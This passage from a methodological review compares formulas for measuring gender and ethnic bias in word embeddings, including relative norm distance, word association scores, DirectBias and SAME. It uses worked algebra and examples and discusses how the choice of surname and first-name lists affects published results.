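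Swinger and colleagues built their measure for a program that searches an embedding for biases without a preset list of groups. The program sorts first names into clusters and other words into categories such as food or occupations, then finds the words in each category most associated with each cluster of names. With two clusters, the score they use to choose words is half the difference between a word's association score and the average association score in its category. Within a category, this score ranks words in the same order as the plain association score, but its zero point is the category's average. If every job in a category leans male, the least male jobs would score as female.

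Joseph and Morgan list the measure of Swinger and colleagues without this adjustment, as a plain difference of mean cosines, which makes it identical to the word association score. The omission does not affect their own results, which are correlations, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know which jobs lean towards which group.

### One name, several formulas

Garg and colleagues use several names for their measure, including "relative norm distance", "relative norm difference" and "bias score". Later papers apply the name "relative norm difference", or just the citation, to different formulas.

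Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) present *WordBias*, an interactive tool that shows a word's bias on gender, race, religion and other categories at once. They say the tool uses the relative norm difference and cite Garg and colleagues, but their formula subtracts one cosine distance from another and doesn't use straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the ones cancel and the score becomes cos(w, v₂) − cos(w, v₁).

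Vallebueno and colleagues likewise attribute a "cosine similarity bias function" to Garg and colleagues. It averages the cosine similarity between the group vector for Asian surnames and each word in a list of words for outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre", then subtracts the corresponding average for White surnames.

The attribution has some basis. Garg and colleagues use distances for all their main results, but in an appendix they check those results with what they call relative cosine similarity, w · v₂ − w · v₁. They leave out the division by length that a cosine normally requires because, they say, all vectors have norm 1. The word vectors do, but the group vectors are shorter. Their "cosine" version therefore uses plain dot products and is the same as the word association score. The function that Vallebueno and colleagues describe does divide by the length of the group vector,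 so it is a third formula.

The table applies each formula to "nurse" in the invented example. The formulas are all arranged so that a positive score means closer to women. Here f is the women's group vector and m is the men's.

| Measure | Formula for one word | Score of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm distance (Garg and colleagues) | ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ | 0.65 |
| Word association score (Caliskan and colleagues); also the cosine version in the appendix of Garg and colleagues | w · f − w · m | 0.57 |
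| Difference of cosines with the group vectors (Ghai and colleagues; Vallebueno and colleagues) | cos(w, f) − cos(w, m) | 0.56 |
| WEFAT score (Caliskan and colleagues) | (w · f − w · m) / standard deviation of the word's cosines | 1.59 |

The second and third scores are close only because both group vectors in the example have lengths near 1. If both had length 0.66, as in the calculation for 20 words, dividing by that length would make every score about 50% larger. Readers comparing scores from two papers therefore have to check the formulas, including the order of subtraction, even if both papers call their measure the relative norm difference.

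## Where the formulas must agree and where they can differ

The relative norm distance is the difference between two straight-line distances, while a projection is a word's position along a line. Garg and colleagues compared the two by calculating correlations. Basic algebra gives the exact relationship between them and shows which words they can disagree about.

### From distances to a projection

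Let w be a target word's vector, and let v₁ and v₂ be the two group vectors. The squared distance from the word to the first group vector is

‖w − v₁‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v₁‖² − 2w · v₁

The same formula holds for v₂. Subtracting one from the other removes ‖w‖², which leaves

‖w − v₁‖² − ‖w − v₂‖² = ‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖² + 2w · (v₂ − v₁)

Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), dividing both sides by the sum of the two distances gives the relative norm distance for one word:

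‖w − v₁‖ − ‖w − v₂‖ = [‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖² + 2w · (v₂ − v₁)] / (‖w − v₁‖ + ‖w − v₂‖)

The word association score, w · (v₂ − v₁), is the word's projection onto the line between the two group vectors, multiplied by the distance between them, which is the same for every word. The relative norm distance takes twice this score, adds an *offset*, ‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖², which is also the same for every word, and divides by the sum of the word's distances to the two groups, which varies from word to word. For "nurse" in the earlier two-dimensional example, the relative norm distance is (1.14 − 0.08) / 1.63 = 0.65, as before.

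Schröder and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for cosines. If d is the difference between the group vectors, the word association score equals cos(w, d) × ‖d‖. The averaged gender direction of Kozlowski and colleagues is also based on a difference between group vectors. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that summing the differences within pairs is equivalent to averaging each side and then subtracting, so the pairing has no effect on the result.

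Within one embedding, and with the same group words, these measures must therefore rank target words in the same order and score the same words as neutral. They differ only in scale and in which group has positive scores. For this to hold, a word that appears in two pairs, such as "her" in Kozlowski and colleagues' list, must count twice in its group's average.

### How the divisor changes the order

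Suppose the women's group vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the men's is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, so the offset is zero. The groups differ only on the first axis. The second axis stands for what they share, such as referring to people, and the third for everything else. The table compares three target words, all of length 1 up to rounding. Positive scores indicate bias towards women.

| Word | Vector | Projection | Sum of distances | Relative norm distance |
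|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.8, 0.520) | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.439 |
| B | (0.3, 0, 0.954) | 0.3 | 2.82 | 0.256 |
| C | (0.4, 0, 0.917) | 0.4 | 2.81 | 0.342 |

A and B have the same projection, but A has a much higher relative norm distance because it is close to both groups, which makes its divisor small. C has a larger projection than A but a smaller relative norm distance, so the two measures rank A and C in opposite orders. If the target words include both kinds of people and things, the relative norm distance would tend to exaggerate the scores of the words for people compared with those for things.

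When the group vectors are equally long, two words on the same side of neutral can swap ranks only if their divisors differ by a larger ratio than their projections. C and A swap because C's projection is 1.33 times A's, but its divisor is 1.71 times A's. Divisors probably vary less in real embeddings. Suppose both group vectors have length 0.66, as in the earlier calculation for 20 words, and the average cosines between occupations and group words range from 0.1 to 0.2. The divisors then differ by at most about 9%, so only occupations with projections within about 9% of each other could swap.

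### Where zero lies

The relative norm distance is zero for a word that is equally far from both group vectors. The projection is zero for a word whose dot products with the two group vectors are equal. Each measure therefore has a boundary between the women's side and the men's side, and both boundaries are perpendicular to the line joining the group vectors. The boundary for the relative norm distance passes through the midpoint between the group vectors and the one for the projection passes through the origin, so the two coincide only if the group vectors have the same length.

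A group vector gets shorter when its group words are more scattered. Suppose the men's words in the example spread out, so that their average shrinks to (−0.3, 0.4, 0), half its former length. The word (0, 0, 1) is at right angles to both group vectors, so its projection is 0. But it is √2, or 1.414, from the women's vector and √1.25, or 1.118, from the men's, so its relative-norm score is 0.296 towards men. A shorter group vector is closer to words in unrelated directions, so the group with the more scattered words appears to be associated with almost everything.

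The projection has a different problem with unequal lengths. The word (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.64 with both group vectors. Its dot product is 0.64 with the women's vector but only 0.32 with the shorter men's vector, so the word association score places it 0.32 towards women. The relative norm distance places it 0.07 towards men. The formula of Ghai and colleagues gives exactly 0 because it uses cosines with the group vectors, which don't depend on the vectors' lengths.

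All of these results are arithmetically correct. The word's mean cosine with the individual men's words is lower because those words point in different directions. Whether this counts as a weaker association with men depends on how association is defined. Rescaling both group vectors to length 1 would remove the offset, and the relative norm distance would then always have the same sign as the difference of cosines.

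### How large the offset could be

A small change in a word list could shift every score. If the 20 words for each gender have an average cosine of 0.4 with one another, each group vector has a squared length of 0.43. Replacing one of the women's words with an unrelated word reduces the squared length of the women's vector to about 0.39. With a typical divisor of 2.2, the resulting change in the offset moves every score about 0.017 towards women. The odd entry "femen" in Garg and colleagues' women's list could have a similar effect in any embedding that contains it.

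A shift of 0.017 is large compared with some results that depend on the zero point. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating occupations' scores to the gender balance of their workers. The intercept is the expected score of an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. In the Google News embedding it was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to −0.002). They noted that the line nearly passes through the origin and took this as a sign that the scores correctly show which gender is more common in an occupation.

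In the historical embeddings, balanced occupations were closer to the men's words in every decade, which Garg and colleagues describe as a "consistent additional bias against women". They may be right, but if the men's group vector had length 0.65 and the women's had length 0.67, the offset alone would be about −0.012, as large as the whole Google News intercept. If the men's vector were longer instead, the offset would hide part of a real lean towards men. Calculating the lengths of the two group vectors would show how much of each intercept the offset explains. A correlation with census figures would not show this, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

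Garg and colleagues made one check that partly answers the concern. For each decade, they calculated the variance of each group's word vectors along each dimension of the embedding. They did this to see whether the quality of the group vectors had changed, but the check also bears on length. For unit vectors, the squared length of the average equals 1 minus the variance summed over all dimensions, so if the variance is steady, the length is too.

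The variances stayed fairly steady for every group except Russian names, though they may have decreased slightly as the amount of training text grew. The offset was therefore probably similar from decade to decade, which makes trends in the scores safer to interpret than the sign of any one score. The offset could still have been far from zero, since two groups can each have a steady variance at different levels.

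It also cannot rule out a drift large enough to affect the smallest trends. The scores of adjectives for competence moved towards women by only 0.005 per decade. A change of about 0.011 in the difference between the squared lengths would produce the same shift. Spread over 300 dimensions, that is a change of less than 0.00004 in the average variance, which is too small to see on a chart whose scale runs to 0.0025.

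Adjectives for physical appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", also count against such a drift. They showed no significant change after the 1960s (P > 0.2), although a moving offset would have shifted them along with the competence words. But a non-significant result doesn't exclude a shift as small as 0.005.

### Testing the algebra against real embeddings

In their appendix, Garg and colleagues scored the same words with distances and with dot products. They report Pearson's r between the two sets of scores for eight combinations of embedding, target words and groups.

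| Embedding and target words | Men and women | White and Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, occupations | .998 | .973 |
| Google News, personality traits | .998 | .993 |
| Historical embedding for 1990, occupations | .997 | .991 |
| Historical embedding for 1990, personality traits | .994 | .999 |

They conclude that the choice between the two formulas "makes no difference". The algebra supports this for rankings and correlations. Only variation in the divisor can move the two sets of scores off a straight line, and the high correlations suggest that the divisor varies little in practice.

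The lowest correlation, .973, allows some disagreement between the two sets of scores. Predicting one set from the other gives a typical error of 23% of a standard deviation, compared with 6% when r is .998, so occupations with similar scores could easily swap ranks. A large offset may contribute to the lower correlation, because dividing it by a different number for each word adds a different amount to each score.

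The table lists only correlations, so it can't show whether the two formulas equal zero in the same cases. It also covers fewer measures than a reader might assume from the paper's text, where Garg and colleagues mention that Bolukbasi and colleagues and Caliskan and colleagues used other measures, then say that their own agrees with "other possible metrics". The table includes the word association score of Caliskan and colleagues, which is the dot-product version, but not WEFAT or the projection onto a principal component used by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

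A second comparison has the same limits. In *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, Gillani and Levy (2019) used cosine distances instead of the distances in the formula when they repeated the analyses of occupations by gender and by Asian and White surnames. They say the two approaches gave "nearly identical results". Before charting each series, they subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation, which would remove any constant offset.

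### Principal component or average difference

The gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues is the first principal component of the pair differences, and it need not match the difference between the group averages. The two directions are identical if all the pair differences point in the same direction. They are therefore always identical with a single pair, such as "she" and "he", and for unit vectors the relative norm distance also has no offset in that case. With several pairs whose differences are not parallel, the two methods can differ for three reasons.

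The order of the words within a pair affects the average but not the principal component. If one of ten pairs lists "he" before "she" and the rest list the female word first, the reversed pair cancels part of the others in the average, so a researcher who averages has to list every pair in the same order. The principal component stays the same because the method squares each difference.

The length of a difference affects the principal component more than the average. A difference twice as long counts twice as much in the average and four times as much in a sum of squares. Suppose nine pair differences have length 0.4 and point along the horizontal axis, and a tenth has length 1.3 and points along the vertical axis. The sums of squares are 1.44 horizontally and 1.69 vertically, so the first component points in the direction of the single unusual pair. The average is (0.36, 0.13), which is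 only about 20 degrees from horizontal.

Scaling every difference to length 1 before the analysis would prevent this, because the horizontal sum would then be 9 and the vertical sum 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled the differences for the chart that shows one dominant component, but the algorithm they give for finding the direction does not include that step. Two programmers could therefore follow the paper and get somewhat different directions.

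How the words are paired affects only the principal component. In another simplified example, the horizontal axis stands for gender and the vertical axis separates pronouns from words for parents. "She" is at (1, 2), "he" at (−1, 2), "mother" at (1, −2) and "father" at (−1, −2). The natural pairs, "she"–"he" and "mother"–"father", both differ by (2, 0), so both methods find the gender axis.

If "she" is paired with "father" and "mother" with "he", the differences become (2, 4) and (2, −4). Their squares sum to 8 horizontally and 32 vertically, so the principal component separates pronouns from parents and does not capture gender. The average difference is still (2, 0). Poor pairing can therefore cause the failure that Schröder and colleagues proved possible with their two-pair example.

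Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, used real text to test the effect of pairing and found that matched gender pairs gave a direction that separated the two groups' words better than shuffled pairs did. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* had to rewrite the code from scratch and reached similar results with embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. The first component put male and female words at opposite ends when the pairs were matched, but put "she" and "his" at the same end after shuffling.

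The problem usually showed in the share of variance, which declined more gradually from one component to the next when the pairs were shuffled. But van der Togt and colleagues found cases where the first component accounted for more variance with shuffled pairs than with matched ones. Looking at the words at each end of the direction is a more direct check.

In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), Schröder, Schulz and colleagues compared the two directions in an experiment where they controlled the bias. They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun and generated sentences to match. They then trained versions of the language model BERT to fill in missing pronouns in these sentences. Scores based on the average difference had a mean R-squared of about 0.4 with the probabilities in the training sentences, compared with about 0.1 for DirectBias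 applied to single words.

The researchers attribute the gap to how the two directions are computed. The angle between the directions averaged 10.9 degrees in models where DirectBias did about as well as the average difference, and 17.6 degrees in models where it did much worse. This supports their explanation, but the angles seem too small to explain the whole gap. The cosine of 17.6 degrees is 0.95, so if the occupations varied equally in all directions, scores from the two directions would still correlate at about r = 0.95.

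Two other factors could widen the gap. The occupations may vary much more perpendicular to the gender direction than along it, which would magnify the effect of a small angle. DirectBias also discards the sign of each score, so the researchers could compare it only with how far each occupation's probability was from 50%. Including signed projections onto the principal component would better separate these explanations.

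### Signed and absolute totals

Two researchers with the same scores for individual words can still reach different conclusions about a whole list. DirectBias uses absolute values, so it measures how far the words are from neutral, whereas the signed total used by Garg and colleagues measures whether the list as a whole leans towards one group.

The difference affects how to read one of the historical findings. Garg and colleagues report that the average occupation score was on the men's side and moved closer to zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, "suggesting that the bias is decreasing". Suppose two occupations both start at −0.10. If both move to −0.05, the average rises to −0.05 and the average absolute score, which measures distance from neutral, falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If one moves to −0.20 and the other to 0.10, the average also rises to −0.05, but the occupations are further apart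 and the average absolute score rises to 0.15.

In their 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues propose reporting two numbers. *Skew* is the average signed score, and *stereotype* is the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, the skew is −0.05 in both cases, while the stereotype is 0 in the first and 0.15 in the second. (The printed formula for stereotype divides by the number of words outside the square root, which would make the result smaller for longer lists. The accompanying text describes an ordinary standard deviation.)

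If every score is too high by the same amount, the skew rises by that amount, but the stereotype, which is a standard deviation, does not change. The average absolute score may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many words are on each side of zero. The standard deviation is therefore the safest of these measures when the zero point is in doubt, although it cannot show whether a list leans towards women or men.

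The full WEAT has a similar strength and weakness. It subtracts the average score of one list of target words from that of another, so any shift common to all the words cancels out, but so does any bias that both lists share. If mathematics and arts words all had the same strong male bias, the test statistic would be zero.

In the experiment with BERT, skew was the only score that correlated significantly with the average lean in the models' pronoun predictions. Its R-squared was 0.21, so it left most of the variation between models unexplained.

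### Formal requirements for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues also set out two conditions that a bias score should meet. A score is *magnitude-comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values are the same for any choice of group words. It is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it is neutral exactly when a word has the same mean cosine with every group. For a list of words, the score must be neutral exactly when this is true of every word in the list, so a total that lets opposite scores cancel out does not meet the second condition.

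The word association score for a single word meets the second condition by definition. It fails the first, because its largest possible value is ‖d‖, the distance between the group vectors. Schröder and colleagues (2024) report that this distance ranges from 0.198 to 5.206 across ten language models. The higher figure can't be right under their definition, because an average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so two such averages can be at most 2 apart. The researchers may have used vectors without scaling them to length 1, in which case the figures exaggerate how much the range of the score varies. The proof does not depend on these figures.

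DirectBias always lies between 0 and 1, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because the principal component can miss the difference between the groups. The researchers propose replacing it with the SAME score, which divides the word association score by ‖d‖ to give cos(w, d). For a list of words, the SAME score is the average of the absolute values. It is the same as DirectBias at c = 1 with the average difference in place of the principal component, and it meets both conditions.

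Their analyses do not include the relative norm distance, but the algebra above is enough to classify it. Its size cannot exceed the distance between the group vectors, because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined. It reaches that limit when the group vectors have length 1 and the target word coincides with one of them, so its range depends on the group words. A value of zero corresponds to equal mean cosines only if the two group vectors are equally long.

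| Score for one word | Same range for any group words | Zero exactly when mean cosines are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Word association score | No | Yes |
| Relative norm distance | No | Only if the group vectors have equal lengths |
| DirectBias | Yes | No |
| SAME | Yes | Yes |

The second condition favours measures built from mean cosines, because it defines an unbiased word as one with equal mean cosines to the two groups. The word at (0, 0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example leans towards women by this definition, although it makes the same angle with both group vectors. A researcher who thinks that scatter among a group's words should not weaken the group's association would reject the condition and use the difference of cosines with the group vectors.

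The first condition is also weaker than its name suggests, since Schröder and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for comparing embeddings. A word reaches the maximum SAME score of 1 only if its vector points exactly along the difference between the groups, and occupation words may come much closer to this in one embedding than in another. A score of 0.1 can therefore be exceptional in one embedding and ordinary in another, even though scores range from −1 to 1 in both.

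## Measuring ethnic bias with names and with more than two groups

All the formulas so far need a list of words for each group. Gender has natural word pairs such as "she" and "he", but ethnicity has no such pairs and involves more than two groups.

Ethnic labels make poor group words. "White" and "black" are also colours, and in the lower-case embeddings of Garg and colleagues, the colour, the ethnic label and the surname "White" share one vector. Writers also tend not to label people from the majority, just as they seldom write "female nurse". Sentences that mention "white people" may therefore be unusual in being about race itself.

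Many researchers use people's names instead. Garg and colleagues chose surnames, while Caliskan and colleagues and Swinger and colleagues chose first names.

### Twenty surnames for each group

Garg and colleagues began with a breakdown of American surnames by ethnicity from the news site FiveThirtyEight. For White, Hispanic and Asian Americans, they listed the 50 surnames with the highest share of people from each group, among the country's 5,000 most common surnames, and added the group's 50 most common surnames. For each group, they kept the 20 candidates that appeared most often, on average, in the texts behind the historical embeddings, and required a minimum number of appearances in every period.

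The first list favours distinctive names, while the second favours typical ones. The last step makes the group vectors more reliable, because vectors are estimated better for words that appear often. But the final list therefore reflects which names appeared in American books over the century, and these may differ from the names Americans had.

Fifteen of the 20 surnames on the Asian list are also on the list of Chinese surnames that the researchers used for another test. The other five are "Cho", "Kim", "Shah", "Khan" and "Singh". The list has no distinctively Japanese or Vietnamese names, so a result about "Asians" mostly concerns people with Chinese surnames.

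Names can have other meanings too. Because the embeddings contain only single words, the vector for "hong" also reflects mentions of Hong Kong, and "cruz" reflects Santa Cruz. The White list omits "smith" and "brown" for no reason given in the published steps, although both are very common surnames and frequent words. The researchers probably removed surnames that double as ordinary words, but someone following only the written procedure could get a different list.

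### Why Black Americans are missing

When Garg and colleagues applied the procedure to Black Americans, it produced almost the same list of surnames as for White Americans, and most people with those surnames were White. Identical lists have identical averages, which gives every word a relative norm distance of zero, so when two lists are almost identical, the scores depend entirely on the few surnames that differ. The researchers therefore left Black Americans out of the study.

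The overlap also affects the results they did publish. Their White list includes "Johnson", "Williams" and "Jackson" and nearly matches the list for Black Americans, so its average also reflects text about Black people. When a word is closer to Asian surnames than to "White" ones, the comparison is really with common English-language surnames.

When two groups' names have the same average vector, a projection can't measure bias either, because there is no direction from one average to the other. Using different names would help. Caliskan and colleagues used first names typical of African Americans and European Americans, and the relative norm distance could be computed with the same lists.

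### Three groups at once

For one analysis of the Google News embedding, Garg and colleagues extended their measure to three groups. The score of a word w for the first group is

½(‖w − v₂‖ + ‖w − v₃‖) − ‖w − v₁‖

This is the word's average distance from the other two group vectors minus its distance from the first. It equals the average of two ordinary relative norm distances, each comparing the first group with one of the others. A positive score means that the word is closer to the first group than to the other two on average.

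"Housekeeper" had the highest Hispanic score, "professor" the highest Asian score and "smith" the highest White score. "Smith" is on the list because it is a surname, and Garg and colleagues excluded it from their regressions. "Mason" was second on the Hispanic list and seventh on the White list, which they describe as a side effect of the formula. "Photographer" was also on both lists, seventh on the Hispanic and tenth on the White.

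This can happen because a word's three scores always add up to zero, so a negative score for one group forces at least one of the others to be positive. Suppose a word is 1.20 from the Hispanic vector, 1.20 from the White vector and 1.32 from the Asian vector. Its scores are then 0.06, 0.06 and −0.12. It ranks high for two groups only because it is farther from the third, and its scores don't differ between Hispanic and White surnames.

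A positive score doesn't mean that the group is the closest to the word. If a word's distance is 1.20 from the Hispanic vector, 1.18 from the White vector and 1.30 from the third group's vector, the Hispanic score is 0.04, although the White vector is closer. Publishing the three pairwise differences along with the combined scores would show such cases.

### One direction for all minorities

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried a much simpler method, projecting their occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "minorities" and "whites". The occupations furthest towards "whites" were "parliamentarian", "advocate", "deputy", "chancellor", "legislator" and "lawyer". Those furthest towards "minorities" were "butler", "footballer", "socialite" and "crooner".

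They describe this as a strong racial stereotype, and the contrast between public office and service or entertainment is easy to recognise. But the direction rests on a single pair of words, and they report no test of that pair like the one they ran on their ten gender pairs. The direction also can't show which minority "butler" or "crooner" is associated with, because it puts all minorities at the same end.

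These occupations can't be compared directly with Garg and colleagues' lists, even though both come from the Google News embedding. The two studies used different groups, group words and sets of occupations, so the formula is only one possible reason for any disagreement.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote the general version of their method with racial and religious bias in mind. It uses sets of matching words instead of pairs. For religion, a set might include "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". The method then works as it does with pairs, except that it can keep more than one direction. Three groups generally need two directions, because three points usually don't lie on one line. Each word then gets two coordinates instead of the single score that a gender direction gives.

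Surnames don't fit this scheme well because they don't come in natural pairs. Twenty surnames can be paired with 20 others in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and the principal component can change with the pairing.

### Choosing a default group

Joseph and Morgan faced this problem when they compared published measures with a survey. Respondents estimated what percentage of the people with a given identity, such as "thug" or "doctor", were White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern or Black. The projection measures of Bolukbasi, Kozlowski, Ethayarajh and their colleagues require an axis with two opposite ends, so each of the five groups had to be paired with an opposite.

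Joseph and Morgan made White the default group, citing psychological research on which race people assume by default. They compared each other group with White, and they compared White with Black, as Kozlowski and colleagues had done. The measures of Garg and colleagues and of Swinger and colleagues didn't require a default group. Measures that adjusted for all the groups together did slightly better in the survey comparison.

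White and Black are each other's partners, so their scores lie on the same line in opposite directions, and each is the other with its sign reversed. Survey respondents who think that most people with some identity are Hispanic can give low percentages for both White and Black, but a projection can't be low for both.

The other consequence of making White the default is that every comparison subtracts the word's dot product with the White group vector, so that dot product affects the word's rank on every scale. Suppose a word has a dot product of 0.10 with the White vector and 0.20 with each of the Black, Hispanic and Asian vectors. It then scores 0.10 towards all three minorities, solely because it is unusually far from White names.

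A projection doesn't need a default group, because it can run from the average of all the group vectors to the vector of one group. Using distances doesn't automatically avoid a default, since most of the ethnic results of Garg and colleagues compare a single minority with White surnames.

### Letting first names form their own groups

Swinger and colleagues use the average of all groups as their point of comparison. With three groups, their score is

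w · (v₁ − μ) = ⅔[w · v₁ − ½(w · v₂ + w · v₃)]

where μ is the average of the three group vectors. Apart from the factor of ⅔, this is the three-group formula of Garg and colleagues with dot products in place of distances. Their program then also subtracts the average for the word's category, as described earlier.

The researchers took first names given to at least 1,000 people in American Social Security records. They removed names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect other meanings. They used a clustering program to sort the remaining names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors, and looked up the demographics afterwards.

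| Examples of names in the cluster | Largest ethnic shares | Female | Average birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latisha, Takiyah | 48% Black, 47% White | 89% | 1978 |
| Dashaun, Jamell | 59% White, 32% Black | 5% | 1984 |
| Miguel, Yareli | 70% Hispanic, 21% White | 56% | 1986 |
| Kamal, Maryam | 56% White, 32% Asian | 65% | 1991 |
| Janice, Jeanette | 84% White, 8% Black | 98% | 1968 |

The clusters contain information about ethnicity, but they mix it with gender and age. Comparing the "Latisha" and "Janice" clusters partly means comparing women born about ten years apart. Even the cluster with the highest share of Black people was less than half Black, so treating it as "the Black group" would be a simplification.

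No cluster of first names represented Asian Americans, even when the researchers increased the number of clusters. When they used surnames from the census, a largely Asian cluster appeared, with names such as "Yu", "Feng" and "Nakamura". They suggest that the difference reflects how Asian Americans choose first names. Surnames can therefore pick out Asian Americans where first names failed, but they did not separate Black from White Americans, a distinction that first names can help to make.

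Many readers would not recognise the groups either. Before asking crowd workers about stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues tested them on matching 36 names to the 12 clusters. Only 37% of the workers got more than half right. That is far better than guessing, which would give about 8% correct answers on average, but it shows that many people don't share associations that a researcher might take for granted.

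### Famous and foreign people

A name in a newspaper usually refers to someone in the news, who may not be typical of an ethnic group or even live in the United States. Swinger and colleagues found that the cluster with "Kamal" and "Maryam" was associated with "cricketer", "villager" and "rupees", which fit news from South Asia better than a stereotype of Asian Americans. "Official" and "secretary" ranked second and third on Garg and colleagues' Asian list, possibly because of articles about Asian governments.

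Famous people cause a related problem in historical books. Garg and colleagues' Hispanic list includes "castro", which would often mean Fidel Castro in late twentieth-century text. Their list of Russian surnames, collected from various websites, includes "pavlov" and "rodin", although the best-known Rodin was a French sculptor.

Vallebueno and colleagues tested how much the choice of Asian surnames matters. They combined the 20 surnames from Garg and colleagues with 200 that another team had sampled from census surnames at least 90% likely to belong to Asians or Pacific Islanders. They also added names from more than 65,000 immigration cases in San Francisco between 1910 and 1940, which contained over 1,300 surnames of people born in China, Japan, India, the Philippines and other parts of Asia.

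Researchers usually drop rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable. Vallebueno and colleagues could keep them because their method carries each vector's margin of error into the final score. Accounting for this error matters more for minorities. In a check with skip-gram, the training method behind the main results of Garg and colleagues, the vectors of the 20 Asian surnames fitted the word counts much less closely than those of the 20 White surnames.

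Vallebueno and colleagues then used the cosine score described earlier to compare Asian and White surnames with words for outsiders in American text from the whole twentieth century. The bias was larger for surnames that appeared more often, so using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the result compared with the full list. They think this is probably because many of the most frequent surnames belong to historical figures such as Gandhi and Mao.

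This is a direct reason for caution about the last step in Garg and colleagues' procedure, which keeps the most frequent surnames. But the longer list is an imperfect standard. Many of its names come from birthplace records, so a child born in Hong Kong to British parents could have added a British surname. The margins of error reflect only the limited amount of text about each word, not uncertainty about which names belong on the list.

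### Rare names and unpleasant words

Frequency can distort the results in another way. In a 2022 study of American cities, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found that a measure of anti-Black bias in tweets mostly tracked how rare Black names were.

The researchers used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. Few areas had enough tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so they first trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas. For each area, they then continued training that model on 500,000 local tweets. They ran WEAT on each area's embedding, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged the scores over five repetitions. A higher score means Black names are closer to unpleasant words, relative to White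 names.

They compared the scores with five other measures for the same areas. The table gives the strength of each relationship in standard deviations. Without controls, these figures are Pearson's r.

| Measure for the area | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (Implicit Association Test) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
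| Stated warmth towards White over Black people | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment among White residents | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| White residents' opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were statistically significant, both without controls and after controlling for poverty, education, population, region and similar factors, but their signs were inconsistent. Areas with more anti-Black language, as measured by WEAT, had more bias on the first two measures but less resentment, opposition and segregation on the other three. A study that considered only significance could have missed this inconsistency and reported that tweets reveal local prejudice.

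None of the five relationships was significant once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White names. They explain this by noting that embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and that people use negative words less often than positive ones. A rare name can therefore end up closer to unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so WEAT gives those areas higher scores. Racial attitudes also vary with the size of the Black population, which would produce the correlations.

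Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the original relationships were spurious. This conclusion is well supported for implicit bias, where the figure fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The support is weaker for segregation, where the figure shrank only to −0.12, no smaller than when they controlled for the Black share of the population. A relationship that is no longer significant isn't necessarily zero. The study compares areas, so it doesn't show that every association between Black names and unpleasant words comes from frequency.

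The study tested only WEAT with word2vec, but the other measures use the same name vectors. If a name's vector has moved towards unpleasant words, its distance from those words has shrunk and its dot product with them has grown. WEAT's subtraction doesn't remove this shift, because the shift affects pleasant and unpleasant words differently.

The same mechanism could affect the historical results. Garg and colleagues found that words for outsiders became steadily less associated with Asian surnames over the twentieth century, except around the Second World War. They attribute the decline to globalisation and changing attitudes. But they didn't control for relative frequency, so if Asian surnames also became more common in print relative to White ones, that alone could have caused part of the decline.

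It isn't obvious how to correct for name frequency. If van Loon and colleagues' explanation is right, rare names should be more strongly associated with negative words, but Vallebueno and colleagues found the stronger association for frequent Asian surnames. The studies differ in their training methods, texts and names, and in historical books a name's fame may affect its associations more than its rarity does. Van Loon and colleagues recommend either controlling for name frequency or training embeddings in a way that removes its influence. Researchers could also analyze rare and common names separately, which would reveal a frequency effect in either direction.

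### Changing the names or changing the formula

Changing either the names or the measure while keeping the other fixed can help show which one is causing a problem. Garg and colleagues tried two formulas on the same White and Asian surnames and found that the two sets of scores were highly correlated. The size of the bias changed when Vallebueno and colleagues used different surnames with the same formula. These results aren't on a common scale, but they suggest that researchers who want to know how much a ranking of occupations depends on their choices should try new names before new formulas.

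Changing the formula would not remove the overlap between Black and White surnames, the influence of famous people or the effects of frequency. A researcher can avoid the default group and the double ranking of "mason" while keeping the same names, because both problems come from how a measure combines several groups.

The zero point depends on both surname lists. The Asian list mixes Chinese, Korean and South Asian surnames, which may be more scattered than the White ones. If so, the relative norm distance would shift every word towards the Asian group. Scaling both groups' average vectors to length 1 would remove that shift, but the Asian group would still consist mostly of Chinese surnames.

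## What each method shows against census figures and surveys

Two formulas can give nearly identical scores and both fail to match the world outside the text, so researchers have compared the scores with census figures, which show who does a job, and with surveys, which show what people think of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ratings from crowd workers. Garg and colleagues used both census figures and surveys, so their results also help show which of the two the scores match more closely.

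### Crowd ratings of occupations

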